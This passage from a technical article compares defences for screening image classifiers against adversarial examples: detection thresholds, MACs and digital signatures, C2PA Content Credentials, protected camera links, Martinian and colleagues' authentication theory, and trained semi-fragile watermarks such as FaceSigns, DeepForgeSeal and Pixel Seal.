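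A factory could make the same mistake if its only camera with an embedder were at the station that inspects defective parts. The classifier might then learn to associate the watermark with defects. Müller and Debus's remedy should work here too, as long as every class includes both marked and unmarked images.

### Choosing a threshold when attacks are rare

Suppose that a camera sends 100,000 marked pictures to a classifier, that some program on the way recompresses each of them once, and that an attacker alters 100 of them with the type 1 CW attack. Assume that the detector rejects 0.5% of honest pictures at a threshold of 0.01 and 3% at 0.0025. These two rates are invented for the example, though both are well within the limits of 6.7% and 27% that the average BER allows. Assume also that the attacks succeed as often as they did in Sun and Yang's test:

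| | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest pictures rejected | 500 | 3,000 |
| Attacked pictures rejected | 38 | 85 |
| Attacked pictures accepted that fool the network | 25 | 6 |
| Share of rejected pictures that are attacks | 7% | 3% |

Most rejected images are legitimate as long as attacks make up less than about 1.3% of the stream at the 0.01 threshold, or less than about 3.4% at 0.0025. The stricter 0.0025 threshold catches more than twice as many attacks, but an image it rejects is less likely to be an attack.

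Moving to the stricter threshold prevents about 20 wrong labels and causes about 2,500 extra false rejections, or roughly 130 for each wrong label prevented. This may be worthwhile if a rejection only means that the camera takes another picture. If each rejection stops a production line until somebody inspects the part, a successful attack would have to be very damaging to justify the stricter threshold. With ten times as many attacks, there would be only about 13 extra false rejections per wrong label prevented, so the right threshold depends on how many attacks occur, which the operator can usually only guess.

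Marking also lowers accuracy, by the same amount at both thresholds. ResNet50V2, the network used in the attack tests, lost 0.49 percentage points, or about 490 additional wrong labels in 100,000 pictures. By a rough estimate, 41% of these attacks would succeed without any check, so the 100 attacks would have caused only about 41 wrong labels. Even with InceptionV3's smaller loss, marking would add about 190. In a stream like this one, the system is worthwhile only if an error chosen by an attacker is many times worse than an ordinary one.

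## Digital signatures and the theoretical limits of tolerating change

An operator can avoid the loss of accuracy and nearly all the missed attacks by signing the picture instead of watermarking it. A signature is a short piece of data that travels with the file and leaves the picture unchanged. The check fails if even one bit of the signed data differs, so it detects even the smallest attack. However, it also fails if someone harmlessly resaves the picture as a JPEG. A watermark is therefore worth its drawbacks only if a program outside the operator's control has to change the picture on its way to the classifier.

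### How a signature detects a change

With a message authentication code (MAC), the camera and the detector share a secret key $k$. The camera computes a short tag from the key and the file $m$, and sends the tag with the file. The detector computes the tag again from the file it receives and rejects the file if the two tags differ. A common type of MAC, HMAC, uses a hash function $H$, which turns a file of any length into a fixed number of bits:

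$$\tau = H\big((k \oplus o)\,\|\,H((k \oplus i)\,\|\,m)\big)$$

The symbol $\|$ joins two strings, and $o$ and $i$ are public constants. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the inner hash, and nobody can predict which ones without the key. The outer hash prevents an attacker who adds data to the end of a file from working out the new tag from the old one.

An attacker without the key can do little better than guess. With a tag of $t$ bits and $q$ attempts, the chance of a successful forgery is at most $q/2^t$, plus a tiny term for any weakness in HMAC. *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication* (Qiu, Fang and Chang, 2026) proposes a 64-bit tag and a limit of $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) attempts per key, which keeps the chance below one in a trillion.

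A digital signature uses two keys. The camera signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Producing a valid signature without the private key would take far more computing power than any attacker has. The detector holds only the public key, so a thief who extracts it cannot sign pictures, as they could with the key from a detector that uses a MAC.

Sun and Yang's watermark has the same weakness as a MAC, because its embedder and detector share one secret. That secret can be several kilobytes long for a single picture, whereas a 32-byte MAC key can authenticate any number of pictures, because each tag depends on both the picture and the key.

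The two methods compare as follows, using Sun and Yang's results at their threshold of 0.01:

| | Signature or MAC | Sun and Yang's watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the picture | None | PSNR of about 39 dB |
| Unchanged file | Accepted | Accepted |
| One recompression at a random quality from 50 to 99 | Rejected | At most 6.7% rejected |
| CW attack designed to survive JPEG | Rejected | 38.4% rejected |
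| Attack that restores every watermark bit | Rejected | Accepted |
| File loses its attached data | Rejected | Accepted |

The last row matters because many programs discard attached data when they save a picture. If the gate rejects every picture without a valid tag, an attacker who removes the tag can only get the picture rejected, which they could also do to a watermarked picture by scrambling it. Rejection doesn't cause a wrong label, but it is still a problem if the system must not lose pictures.

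### Signed picture files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and OpenAI, publishes an open standard for signed media called Content Credentials. The signing device or program attaches a manifest containing statements about the file, such as "created" or "edited", and a digital signature that covers them (C2PA, 2025). One required statement is a "hard binding", a cryptographic hash of the file's contents, so any change to the hashed data invalidates the manifest. A certificate connects the signer's key to an authority on a public trust list.

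C2PA's specification allows the hash to leave out parts of the file, so a gate in front of a classifier should confirm that the hash covers all the image data. C2PA stresses that a valid manifest shows only that the recorded history is intact and comes from a trusted signer, not that the picture is true. A trusted photo-editing program could sign an adversarial example and correctly record it as an edited picture. Operators would therefore want the gate to accept only pictures signed by their own cameras, and perhaps by a few known programs.

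Those programs can solve the recompression problem. A program that has to resize or recompress a picture can check the camera's signature, make the change and sign the result, listing the original as an "ingredient". If the operator controls every program on the path, signatures are enough without a watermark.

On the open internet, the operator rarely has such control. According to C2PA, platforms that don't support the standard routinely remove or corrupt manifests, for example when a social network makes a smaller copy of a picture. C2PA's remedy is a "soft binding", either a watermark or a fingerprint computed from the picture's content. A verifier uses it to find a stored copy of the lost manifest.

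The C2PA specification forbids using a soft binding as a hard one. This matters for a classifier because the recovered manifest contains the hash of the original file, which no longer matches the recompressed copy, so the verifier can learn where the picture came from but not whether somebody has since made a small adversarial change. C2PA therefore uses watermarks to identify pictures, not to detect damage as Sun and Yang do.

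### Protected camera links in vehicles

Cars can protect the connection between the camera and the computer instead of the picture file. The MIPI Alliance, an industry group, maintains CSI-2, an interface that carries data from image sensors to processors. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSI-2 Security Forum Kicks Off 2023 Education Program* describes security extensions that protect this data from the source of the pixels to the component that uses them. The extensions authenticate the components, so an attacker can't simply connect an unauthorized one. They can also detect changes to the data and encrypt it. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes a companion specification that protects the commands sent to the sensor.

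Protection can be adjusted for each frame. According to MIPI Alliance, the highest level protects the whole frame, intermediate levels protect only some of its data, and the lowest provides no integrity protection. Only the highest level reliably stops adversarial changes on the link, because with partial protection an attacker could confine the changes to the unprotected data. An attacker on Sun and Yang's system can similarly confine changes to coefficients that hold no watermark bits.

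A watermark adds little if a self-driving car's classifier runs on the processor that receives the pictures over a fully protected link, because nobody can change them on the way without detection. The link's protection ends at that processor, so a car that uploads its pictures to a classifier elsewhere needs something that travels with the file, such as a signature or a watermark.

### Authenticating a picture that may change

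A file's signature becomes invalid when untrusted processing has to change the file. In *Authentication with Distortion Criteria*, Martinian, Wornell and Chen (2005) worked out what is possible in that case. In their model, an encoder turns the original $S$ into a slightly different version $X$. An editor, which may be an ordinary compression program or an attacker, turns $X$ into $Y$. The decoder, which shares a secret with the encoder, either produces a reconstruction of $S$ or rejects $Y$.

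The designer first chooses a reference channel, a statistical description of the changes that the decoder must tolerate. For example, the reference channel might flip each bit with a probability of 1%. Attackers and other editors can change the picture however they like, but the decoder should accept the result only if the changes are consistent with the reference channel.

The system introduces two kinds of distortion. Encoding distortion, $D_e$, is the difference between the original and the version the encoder releases. Reconstruction distortion, $D_r$, is the difference between the original and the decoder's output.

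Martinian and colleagues also require the reconstruction to be independent of the editor's changes. This is the main difference from Sun and Yang's detector, which passes on a rounded version of the picture it received. Martinian and colleagues' decoder identifies the version the encoder chose and bases its reconstruction on that. Such a decoder, placed in front of a classifier, would completely remove any adversarial change within the permitted range.

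They proved exactly which pairs of distortions are possible. The encoder hides a description $U$ of the original in the picture, and the decoder builds its reconstruction from $U$ alone. A pair $(D_e, D_r)$ is attainable if and only if some choice of $U$ keeps both distortions within these limits and satisfies

$$I(U;Y) \ge I(U;S)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. A more detailed description has a larger $I(U;S)$ and allows a better reconstruction. However, the decoder has to read the description from the edited picture, so $I(U;S)$ can't exceed $I(U;Y)$, the amount of information still readable after the permitted edits.

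### The binary case

Suppose the original is a long string of random bits, the reference channel flips each bit with probability $p$, and distortion is the share of bits that differ.

If $p = 0$, the decoder tolerates no changes. Both distortions can then be zero, which is the ordinary case of a digital signature.

If $p > 0$ and the encoder is not allowed to change the string, authentication is useless because the decoder can do no better than guess each bit ($D_r = 1/2$). The encoder has to alter the string to make it recognisable after the permitted edits.

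Altering a share $p$ of the bits is enough. Let the description be the released string itself, $U = X$, and let it differ from the original in a share $p$ of its bits. With $h$ again standing for binary entropy,

$$I(U;S) = 1 - h(p), \qquad I(U;Y) = 1 - h(p)$$

The two sides are equal, so the condition holds. The decoder recovers $X$, which differs from the original in a fraction $p$ of the bits. Both distortions therefore equal $p$, and the point $(p, p)$ is attainable.

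For example, with 100,000 bits and $p = 0.01$, the encoder changes about 1,000 bits, and the editor may flip about 1,000 more. The decoder undoes all of the editor's changes but leaves the encoder's in place.

No system can push $D_r$ below $p$, however much the encoder changes the original. In the extreme case, the encoder could compress the original, sign the result and protect it with an error-correcting code. The released string would look nothing like the original, with $D_e = 1/2$, but the reconstruction would still have a distortion of $p$.

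A receiver who didn't need authenticity could accept the edited string, which gives $D_e = 0$ and $D_r = p$. To get an equally good reconstruction that is also authentic, the encoder has to change a share $p$ of the bits. Martinian and colleagues therefore conclude that security requires extra distortion in this problem.

### Why extra protection from forgery is cheap

The price is for having authentication at all. Making forgery harder adds almost nothing to it, as the construction in their proof shows.

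The encoder and decoder use a public list of possible signals, called codewords, spaced far enough apart that permitted edits can't turn one into another. A secret key marks a small random fraction of them, $2^{-n\gamma}$, as admissible, where $n$ is the length of the signal and $\gamma$ is a small number that the designer chooses. The encoder changes the original into a nearby admissible codeword. The decoder finds the codeword closest to what it receives and accepts it only if it is admissible.

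A small change leaves the nearest codeword the same, so the decoder removes the change. A larger change may lead to another codeword, but an attacker doesn't know which codewords are admissible. The chance of reaching another admissible codeword is at most $2^{-n\gamma}$, whatever method the attacker uses.

A smaller admissible fraction makes forgery harder, but the encoder then has to move a little further to reach an admissible codeword. Martinian and colleagues illustrate this with a normally distributed signal and normally distributed permitted noise. The encoder's squared error is then roughly $2^{2\gamma}$ times the variance of the noise the decoder tolerates. They suggest $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$. For the 50,176 brightness values of a 224 by 224 picture, the chance of forgery would be $2^{-224}$, and the squared error would rise by only 0.6%.

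Greater security from forgery requires hardly any extra distortion, but tolerating more noise requires much more. Doubling the tolerated noise variance doubles the encoder's squared error, which lowers PSNR by 3 dB. With Sun and Yang's threshold, however, security does suffer, because raising it to tolerate more recompression also lets more attacks through.

Martinian and colleagues also describe a layered system, in which the decoder produces a detailed reconstruction after light edits and a coarse one after heavier edits. A classifier could then still label a heavily compressed picture, though it would have less detail to use.

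These limits apply to idealized signals. The theory assumes that a signal's values are independent and that permitted edits act on each value separately, so it doesn't cover cropping or resizing. Martinian and colleagues expect similar results for more realistic signals. But their proof uses random codebooks that are far too large to search, and they left much of the design of practical codes to later research.

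### The objection to thresholds

Martinian and colleagues object to accepting a picture if its watermark is only slightly damaged. Such a system is meant to reject edits that change what the picture means, but the decoder can't measure meaning, so it measures damage to the watermark instead. An attacker who finds an edit that changes the meaning a lot and the watermark only a little can get the picture accepted. The researchers argue that such edits will always exist in practice, because nobody can write down a perfect measure of meaning, and they call these systems "intrinsically less secure" than their own.

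Their system also relies on a measure of distortion, but flaws in that measure do less harm. The encoder may change details that matter to the viewer, or the reconstruction may lose them. An attacker can't exploit these flaws to get a forged picture accepted, because the decoder's test for admissible codewords doesn't depend on what the picture means.

Classifiers make the objection much stronger. For a human viewer, a small change to the pixels usually changes the meaning little, so the amount of damage is at least a rough guide to how much the meaning has changed. For a classifier, the meaning of a picture is its label, which an adversarial example changes while doing very little damage. The mismatch that Martinian and colleagues warned about is therefore the normal case here, and the CW pictures that passed Sun and Yang's detector are examples.

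A defender of thresholds can reply that they are simple and operators can tighten them. Sun and Yang's method needs no elaborate code, and their strictest threshold stopped most of the CW pictures that had got through at a threshold of 0.01. Their detector's rounding is also a step towards the kind of reconstruction that Martinian and colleagues propose.

The reply is valid but limited. No threshold stops an attacker who keeps every watermark bit correct, and tightening it gives up the tolerance that was the reason to use a watermark. If the operator can accept a threshold of zero, a signature works better. The threshold approach is most defensible when some recompression is unavoidable, attacks are fairly crude and an occasional miss isn't disastrous.

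### Signing what survives compression

In an appendix, Martinian and colleagues combine their system with an ordinary digital signature. The encoder signs the reconstruction that the decoder is supposed to recover, then hides the signature in the image. The decoder computes the reconstruction, checks the signature against it, and rejects the image if the check fails.

An operator could try a simple version of this with JPEG. The camera saves the picture at quality 50 and signs the quantized DCT coefficients instead of the file. The detector rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of its quality-50 step. If someone has resaved the picture at a higher quality, this recovers the signed values by Lin and Chang's lemma, so the signature is still valid. The detector then gives the classifier the picture rebuilt from those values. An attacker's change either disappears in the rounding or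 invalidates the signature, so this design needs no threshold.

The conversion to pixels and back adds small errors that the lemma doesn't cover, but they are usually too small to matter. If the new quality is 75, a brightness coefficient can be off by a further 2.5 or so before it rounds to the wrong number, and rounding the pixel values typically moves it by only about 0.3. At qualities close to 50, even a very small further error can make it round to the wrong number. Clipping at pure black or white can cause larger errors at any quality.

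The main drawback is that one wrong coefficient makes the signature invalid, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 brightness coefficients. Sun and Yang's detector, by contrast, tolerates 31 wrong bits. Unless the classifier works without colour, the signature also has to cover the colour channels, whose resolution many programs reduce when they save a picture. The classifier would also always receive a quality-50 picture. Before choosing this design over a watermark, an operator would need to measure how much that reduces accuracy and how many legitimate pictures fail verification.

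### Restoring the original picture

Another approach is to hide a compressed copy of the original in the picture. The decoder extracts the copy, checks its signature or authentication code, and compares it with the picture it received. Martinian and colleagues showed that this "self-embedding" is usually inefficient. A useful copy of the original takes up more space than the picture can reliably hide. In the binary case, suppose the encoder may change 5% of the bits and the editor may flip another 5%. By their formulas, even the best self-embedding system gives a reconstruction with about 31% of its bits wrong, while the best possible system gets 5% wrong.

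Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem for AI-generated pictures. A diffusion model makes a picture from a text prompt and random starting noise, which is determined by a short number called a seed. The same model with the same settings, prompt and seed always produces the same picture, so the prompt and seed can replace the compressed copy. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to compress prompts without loss, to an average of 73 bits for ordinary image captions and 380 bits for the longer prompts that people write for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

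The scheme works in these steps:

1. The sender compresses the prompt and combines it with the seed and some information needed for decoding.
2. The sender computes a 64-bit HMAC tag for this message and adds it.
3. An existing watermarking method hides the message in the starting noise, and the model generates the picture from that noise.
4. The receiver runs the model backwards to estimate the starting noise, extracts the message and checks the tag.
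5. If the tag is valid, the receiver generates the original picture again from the message and compares it with the one that arrived.

Qiu and colleagues tested the scheme with three watermarking methods, using 100 pictures for each test. The table gives the share of pictures from which the receiver recovered the whole message with a valid tag. The first five rows are for Stable Diffusion prompts, and the last is for a separate set of editing tasks:

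| Change to the picture | PRC | Gaussian Shading | T2SMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 96% | 93% | 98% |
| Blur | 99% | 74% | 100% |
| Median filter (smoothing) | 93% | 58% | 93% |
| New picture made from the old noise | 96% | 89% | 99% |
| Edits with GPT Image | 64% | 70% | 76% |

Every failure in the first four rows is a legitimate picture that was wrongly rejected. T2SMark rejected at most 7% of pictures, but Gaussian Shading rejected 42% after median filtering. With the shorter captions it rejected only 5%, probably because a short message leaves more room for repeating each bit.

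High rates in the last two rows indicate a weakness. The fifth row shows reprompting, an attack in which the attacker estimates the starting noise of a watermarked picture and uses it with a different prompt to make a completely different picture. Between 89% and 99% of these forgeries still contained the original message with a valid tag. The tag proves that the sender wrote the message, but not that the sender made the picture containing it.

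The scheme's security against such forgeries therefore depends on the comparison in the last step, which Qiu and colleagues leave to each user. They measured how well two competing methods, SemBind and SEAL, distinguish forgeries from genuine pictures, but in the same table they give no score for their own scheme and claim "forgery resistance by design". They argue that the receiver rejects a forgery either because the message is unreadable or because the comparison reveals the change. This argument is sound if the comparison is reliable, and a person could hardly miss a completely different picture. A subtle adversarial change is much harder to distinguish from the effects of JPEG compression, so a comparison based on visible differences would bring back the problem with thresholds.

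A classifier could avoid the comparison by labelling the regenerated original instead of the received picture. An attacker could then prevent recovery but couldn't alter the classifier's input, as in Martinian and colleagues' theory. However, the receiver would have to run the image model 50 steps backwards and 50 forwards for every picture, and would need software and hardware that reproduce the sender's calculations exactly. The scheme can't work for photographs taken with a camera, because they have no prompt and seed from which to regenerate them.

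## Watermarks trained to break only under harmful edits

According to Martinian and colleagues, nobody can write down a measure of a picture's meaning. Since 2022, researchers have tried to learn one by training neural networks on examples of harmless and harmful edits. The networks embed a watermark that survives the harmless edits and breaks under the harmful ones. This works well for deepfakes, in which someone swaps or alters a face. But a watermark trained to ignore unimportant changes may also ignore adversarial examples, which change nothing that a viewer would notice.

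### Training the two networks together

A trained watermark needs two networks. The encoder takes a picture $x$ and a string of bits $s$ and produces a marked picture $x_w$. The decoder takes a picture and estimates each bit as a value between 0 and 1. Training determines where the bits go, whereas Sun and Yang chose their 16 positions themselves.

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2022), in *FaceSigns*, describe what they believe is the first semi-fragile watermark based on deep learning. In each training step, they mark a picture and make two altered copies of it, one with a benign change and one with a malicious change. The decoder reads $s_b$ from the benign copy and $s_m$ from the malicious one. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

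$$L = L_{\text{img}}(x, x_w) + c_M\big[\,\|s - s_b\|_1 - \|s - s_m\|_1\,\big]$$

The first term is small when the marked picture looks like the original. In the brackets, the first part is the decoder's error after a benign change, and the second is its error after a malicious one. The second part is subtracted, so the loss falls when the decoder misreads a maliciously altered picture. The constant $c_M$ sets how much the bits matter compared with picture quality.

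The image term combines several measures:

$$L_{\text{img}} = L_1 + L_2 + c_p L_{\text{LPIPS}} + c_g \log(1 - A(x_w))$$

$L_1$ and $L_2$ measure absolute and squared pixel differences. LPIPS compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the two pictures. $A$ is a third network, trained at the same time to tell original pictures from marked ones. The last term falls as the marked picture becomes harder for $A$ to distinguish from an original.

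JPEG's rounding step prevents the gradients needed for training from passing through, so Neekhara and colleagues used Shin and Song's smooth approximation of JPEG. Sun and Yang's type 1 attacker used the same approximation.

### FaceSigns

FaceSigns embeds 128 bits in a 256 by 256 pixel image. Neekhara and colleagues trained it on CelebA, which has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, and kept 1,000 images for testing. The benign changes in training were blur, JPEG compression at qualities 40, 60 and 80, saturation and contrast changes, shrinking and re-enlarging, and small shifts and rotations.

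They didn't train on real deepfakes, because the decoder might then have learned to recognise only those particular programs. Instead, they partly removed the watermark from the eyes, nose and lips:

$$g_m(x_w) = M \cdot x_w + (1 - M)\cdot x$$

The mask $M$ is 1 outside the eyes, nose and lips and a small number inside them. If that number is 0.1, a tenth of the watermark remains on these features. The reasoning is that any program that replaces a face also replaces the watermark on it.

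They then tested the system on edits it had not seen in training. The table gives the share of bits that the decoder read correctly. It includes a second version of FaceSigns, trained without malicious changes, and StegaStamp, an earlier watermark built for robustness:

| Change to the marked picture | FaceSigns | FaceSigns trained only on benign changes | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
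| JPEG at quality 50 | 98.4% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| "Aden" Instagram filter | 97.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| SimSwap face swap | 64.9% | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| FSFT face swap | 52.2% | 89.8% | 97.4% |
| FaceSwap face swap | 31.8% | 69.0% | 97.4% |

A detector that rejects pictures with too few correct bits can therefore tell harmful edits from benign ones. Neekhara and colleagues report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.996, meaning that a randomly chosen face-swapped picture has fewer correct bits than a randomly chosen benignly edited one 99.6% of the time. AUC summarizes separation across all possible thresholds, so it doesn't measure how many pictures a detector would wrongly reject at a particular threshold.

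The 31.8% bit accuracy in the last row is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing because the minus sign in the loss rewards the decoder for getting bits wrong after harmful edits. The best way to get more than half of them wrong is to recognise the edit and reverse the answer. The decoder is therefore partly a classifier of tampering, so adversarial examples may be able to mislead it.

FaceSigns also needs a much looser threshold than Sun and Yang's 1%. The Aden filter leaves about 3 of the 128 bits wrong on average, but a 1% threshold would allow only one. With a 10% threshold, for example, the detector would accept a picture with up to 12 wrong bits, so it would catch an adversarial change only if the change flipped at least 13. The marked pictures had a PSNR of 36.08 dB, about 3 dB below Sun and Yang's.

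### DeepForgeSeal

*DeepForgeSeal*, from November 2025, differs from FaceSigns mainly in that it stores the bits in a summary of the picture's content and trains against an attacker that also learns.

The summary comes from CLIP, which turns a picture into a feature vector $f(x)$, a list of numbers whose direction reflects what the picture shows. Two photographs of the same scene usually have similar vectors even if one is darker or more compressed. The watermark works as follows:

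1. The embedder and detector share a secret key $K$, which determines the message $M$. The detector can regenerate the message, so nobody has to store it with the picture.
2. A network turns the key into a set of directions $d_1, \dots, d_L$ in CLIP's feature space, one for each bit.
3. A second network calculates a small shift $p$ to the picture's feature vector. After the shift, the vector's component along each direction should be close to one fixed value for a 1 and another for a 0.
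4. A third network produces the marked picture $x'$ from the shifted vector $f(x) + p$.
5. The detector computes the CLIP vector of the picture it receives, measures its component along each direction, and converts these measurements into bits. It rejects the picture if the BER exceeds a threshold $\lambda$.

The training loss has three parts:

$$L_W = \alpha\,\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2^2 + \beta\,\text{CE}(M, \varpi) - \gamma\,\text{BER}(M, M')$$

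The first loss term keeps the marked picture's CLIP vector close to the original's. The second, a cross-entropy, penalises wrong estimates $\varpi$ of the message. The third rewards bit errors, and the paper's formula applies it to the marked picture itself, where it would work against the second. It makes sense only if it applies to maliciously edited copies, as in FaceSigns. The paper calls it a "conditional fragility objective", which suggests that this is the intention.

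The equations must also leave out part of the design. CLIP vectors typically have 512 or 768 numbers, while a 1024 by 1024 test picture has over three million colour values, so many different pictures have nearly the same CLIP vector. No part of the loss compares pixels, either. Yet the reported PSNR is 48.39 dB, which means a typical colour value changes by only about 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The third network presumably receives the original picture as well.

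The attacker is another network. It takes the watermarked image's CLIP vector as input and selects which edits to apply and how strongly, from a set that includes both JPEG compression and face swaps. It receives a reward when the detector fails to read the message, and more for edits that move the CLIP vector a long way and for edited images that resemble earlier ones on which reading failed. As the watermark improves, the attacker tries new combinations of edits, so the training examples keep getting harder.

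The watermark's ability to distinguish benign edits from malicious ones depends mostly on this attacker. In tests on the validation images of CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, a version trained without the attacker read 61% of the bits after benign edits and 59% after malicious ones, too small a difference to be useful. With random combinations of edits, the figures were 87% and 31%, and with the trained attacker, they were 99% and 12%.

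### How much DeepForgeSeal improves on earlier systems

*DeepForgeSeal* reports training on 60,000 faces from the FFHQ collection. The only malicious edits in training were face swaps and changes to hair colour, expression and age. The main tests used CelebA and CelebA-HQ, with deepfakes from six generators. The paper compares its method with eight detectors that need no watermark and five systems that watermark images in advance, including FaceSigns, EditGuard and VINE.

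Accuracy ranged from 92% to 99% on CelebA and from 95% to 99% on CelebA-HQ. The lowest score on both datasets was for CIAGAN, which anonymizes faces. FakeShield, a detector that needs no watermark, also scored 92% against CIAGAN on CelebA.

DeepForgeSeal reports improvements of over 4.5% on CelebA and over 5.3% on CelebA-HQ in its abstract. These figures match the relative gains over a single baseline, EditGuard, with one generator in each collection, from 88% to 92% for CIAGAN on CelebA and from 93% to 98% for StarGAN2 on CelebA-HQ. VINE did better than EditGuard in both tests. Averaged over the six generators, DeepForgeSeal beat VINE by about 2 percentage points on each collection, which is less than half the improvement the abstract suggests.

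A separate test measured how many bits each system read correctly after various changes:

| Change to the marked picture | FaceSigns | VINE | DeepForgeSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| Noise | 73% | 81% | 98% |
| Regeneration by an AI model to remove the watermark | 87% | 94% | 98% |
| Changes optimised to remove the watermark | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| SimSwap face swap | 52% | 31% | 24% |
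| HyperReenact (changes pose and expression) | 51% | 48% | 6% |

DeepForgeSeal's 6% again comes from a decoder that reverses the message when it recognises an edit. VINE's 31% is harder to explain, because its designers built it to survive edits and had no reason to reward wrong bits. Perhaps the test used a fixed message that happened to differ from VINE's usual output on damaged pictures.

The two removal attacks matter most for screening a classifier's inputs. *DeepForgeSeal* lists them among the benign edits because they leave the face unchanged, and counts the watermark's survival as a success. But an attacker makes these edits deliberately, so a screening system would ideally reject both images. One that used this watermark would read nearly every bit correctly and accept them.

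### Hiding a description of the picture

Another approach embeds a description of the original image in a watermark that survives harmful edits. The detector then compares that description with the image it receives. *Of-SemWat* (2025) embeds a written description under a key that the encoder and decoder share, and *All in One* (2026) embeds the positions of facial landmarks and an identifier.

Kim, Baek and Park (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking for Malicious Image Manipulation Detection*, embed a compressed CLIP vector. Their encoder reduces the 512 numbers to 100 and keeps only the sign of each, so the description fits into 100 bits. VINE writes these bits into the picture. To recover the description, the decoder turns each bit back into a sign $s_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and gives it a typical size from the training data:

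$$\hat z_i = \mu_i + s_i\,\sigma_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $i$-th number. A network then expands the 100 values into an approximate CLIP vector of the original.

Editing the picture flips some of the bits, so Kim and colleagues flipped up to 10 at random during training. They compared the recovered vector with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.819 with 10 wrong bits and 0.717 with 30, compared with 0.812 and 0.698 for the best competing method.

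A second network, SDA-Net, maps the recovered vector and the received picture's vector into a smaller space, where it has learned typical positions for normal, violent and sexual pictures. The distance between the two points is the drift:

$$\Delta = \|z_{\text{recon}} - z_{\text{manip}}\|_2$$

SDA-Net also reports whether the picture has moved closer to one of the three typical positions. In the only example Kim and colleagues trace, an AI editor added violence to a normal picture. Marking the picture moved it by 1.98, and the edit took it to 4.65 from its starting point, with 2.3 of movement towards the violent category. SDA-Net still classified the edited picture as normal, so only the movement indicated the harmful edit.

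One example can't show how often such a system raises false alarms. Kim and colleagues also measured these distances from the original picture, but a detector in use would have only the recovered approximation. That approximation is coarse, with an average similarity to the original of 0.83, an angle of about 34 degrees, even when every bit is correct. If an attack turned the picture's CLIP vector by 20 degrees in an unrelated direction, the similarity would fall only to about 0.78. This drop of about 0.05 is smaller than the ordinary variation between pictures, which has a standard deviation of about 0.07.

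A surviving record of a picture's original CLIP vector could still reveal an adversarial example that misleads CLIP, because such an example has to change the vector even if a viewer sees no difference. A written description would be less useful if a person compared it with the picture, since an altered picture of a stop sign still fits the words "a stop sign". However, an attacker targeting a different classifier could use a public CLIP model to search for a change that fools that classifier but barely changes the CLIP vector.

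### Whether an adversarial change would break the watermark

Nobody appears to have published a test of a semi-fragile trained watermark against adversarial examples aimed at a classifier. Training rewards the networks for recovering the watermark's bits correctly after changes that preserve the visible content, and adversarial changes also preserve it. The watermark may therefore survive, and the detector would then wrongly accept the image. This inference depends on how well the networks generalise to a kind of change they never saw in training.

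The FaceSigns decoder learned to fail when the watermark was missing from the eyes, nose and lips. An adversarial change instead adds a faint pattern on top of the watermark, without removing it from any particular area. A photograph of a road sign also has no facial features, so the malicious edits used in training have no obvious equivalent.

DeepForgeSeal provides stronger evidence, because 99% of its watermark bits survived changes optimised to remove them. Changes designed to disturb something else will probably do no more damage. However, the test used faces, and the result may depend on how strong the changes were.

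Wu and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They measured the harm that watermarks do to deepfake detectors, and also trained a watermark that helps the detectors. Its pattern works like an adversarial perturbation in reverse, pushing a detector from the wrong answer to the right one, while a decoder can still read the bits. This shows that one small pattern can change a network's output and leave a message readable. But this pattern was itself the watermark and was designed to have both effects, whereas an attacker who alters a picture after it is marked may disturb the bits by accident.

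Attacks on CLIP are the most likely exception. A classifier built on CLIP compares the direction of the picture's vector with those of the possible labels, so an attack has to turn that vector. DeepForgeSeal stores its bits in the same vector, and a large enough turn should flip some of them. Whether enough bits flip depends on the threshold and on how much of the turn lies along the secret directions. An attack on a different network, such as the ResNet in Sun and Yang's tests, may hardly turn the CLIP vector.

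A tester could watermark photographs, use them to attack a classifier with PGD and CW, and compare the watermark bit errors with those from ordinary recompression. If the attacks caused no more errors than recompression did, no threshold could separate the two.

### When surviving more makes a watermark less useful

Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark by Souček and colleagues, shows the problem. Its training includes no malicious edits, so the networks learn only to hide the message and to read it back after cropping, compression and similar changes. When the researchers cropped marked pictures to half their area, changed the brightness and saved them as JPEGs at quality 40, the decoder still read 91% of the bits in AI-generated pictures and 94% in photographs.

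This works well for tracing where a picture came from. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) uses Pixel Seal for this and counts the watermark as present if at least 75% of the bits are right. A picture can have 64 wrong bits and still pass, while Sun and Yang's threshold would allow only two in a message of that length. To fail the 75% check, an adversarial change that a viewer can't see would have to damage the watermark far more than the combined crop, brightness change and compression did.

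An operator could set a stricter threshold, but it would have to stay above the 1% to 2% of Pixel Seal's bits (3 to 5 on average) that are wrong after compression alone. The stricter threshold would catch an adversarial example only if the attack caused more errors than compression does, and the watermark is trained to keep both kinds of error low.

Some of this resistance arises because many decoders shrink large pictures first, which smooths out fine disturbances. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 32 watermarks, found slightly better survival at high resolution for this reason. Classifiers usually shrink their inputs too, so an attack that survives the classifier's resizing may also survive the decoder's, though that is not enough to break the watermark.

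The two versions of FaceSigns differ only in whether their training included malicious changes, so comparing them isolates the effect of including those changes. After a SimSwap face swap, the version trained without them still recovered 97.3% of the watermark's bits, a higher rate than many systems reach after compression. A detector based on that version would accept the swapped face as genuine. *StreamMark* (2026) makes the same point about audio, where a watermark that survives the replacement of the speaker's voice gives no sign of the change.

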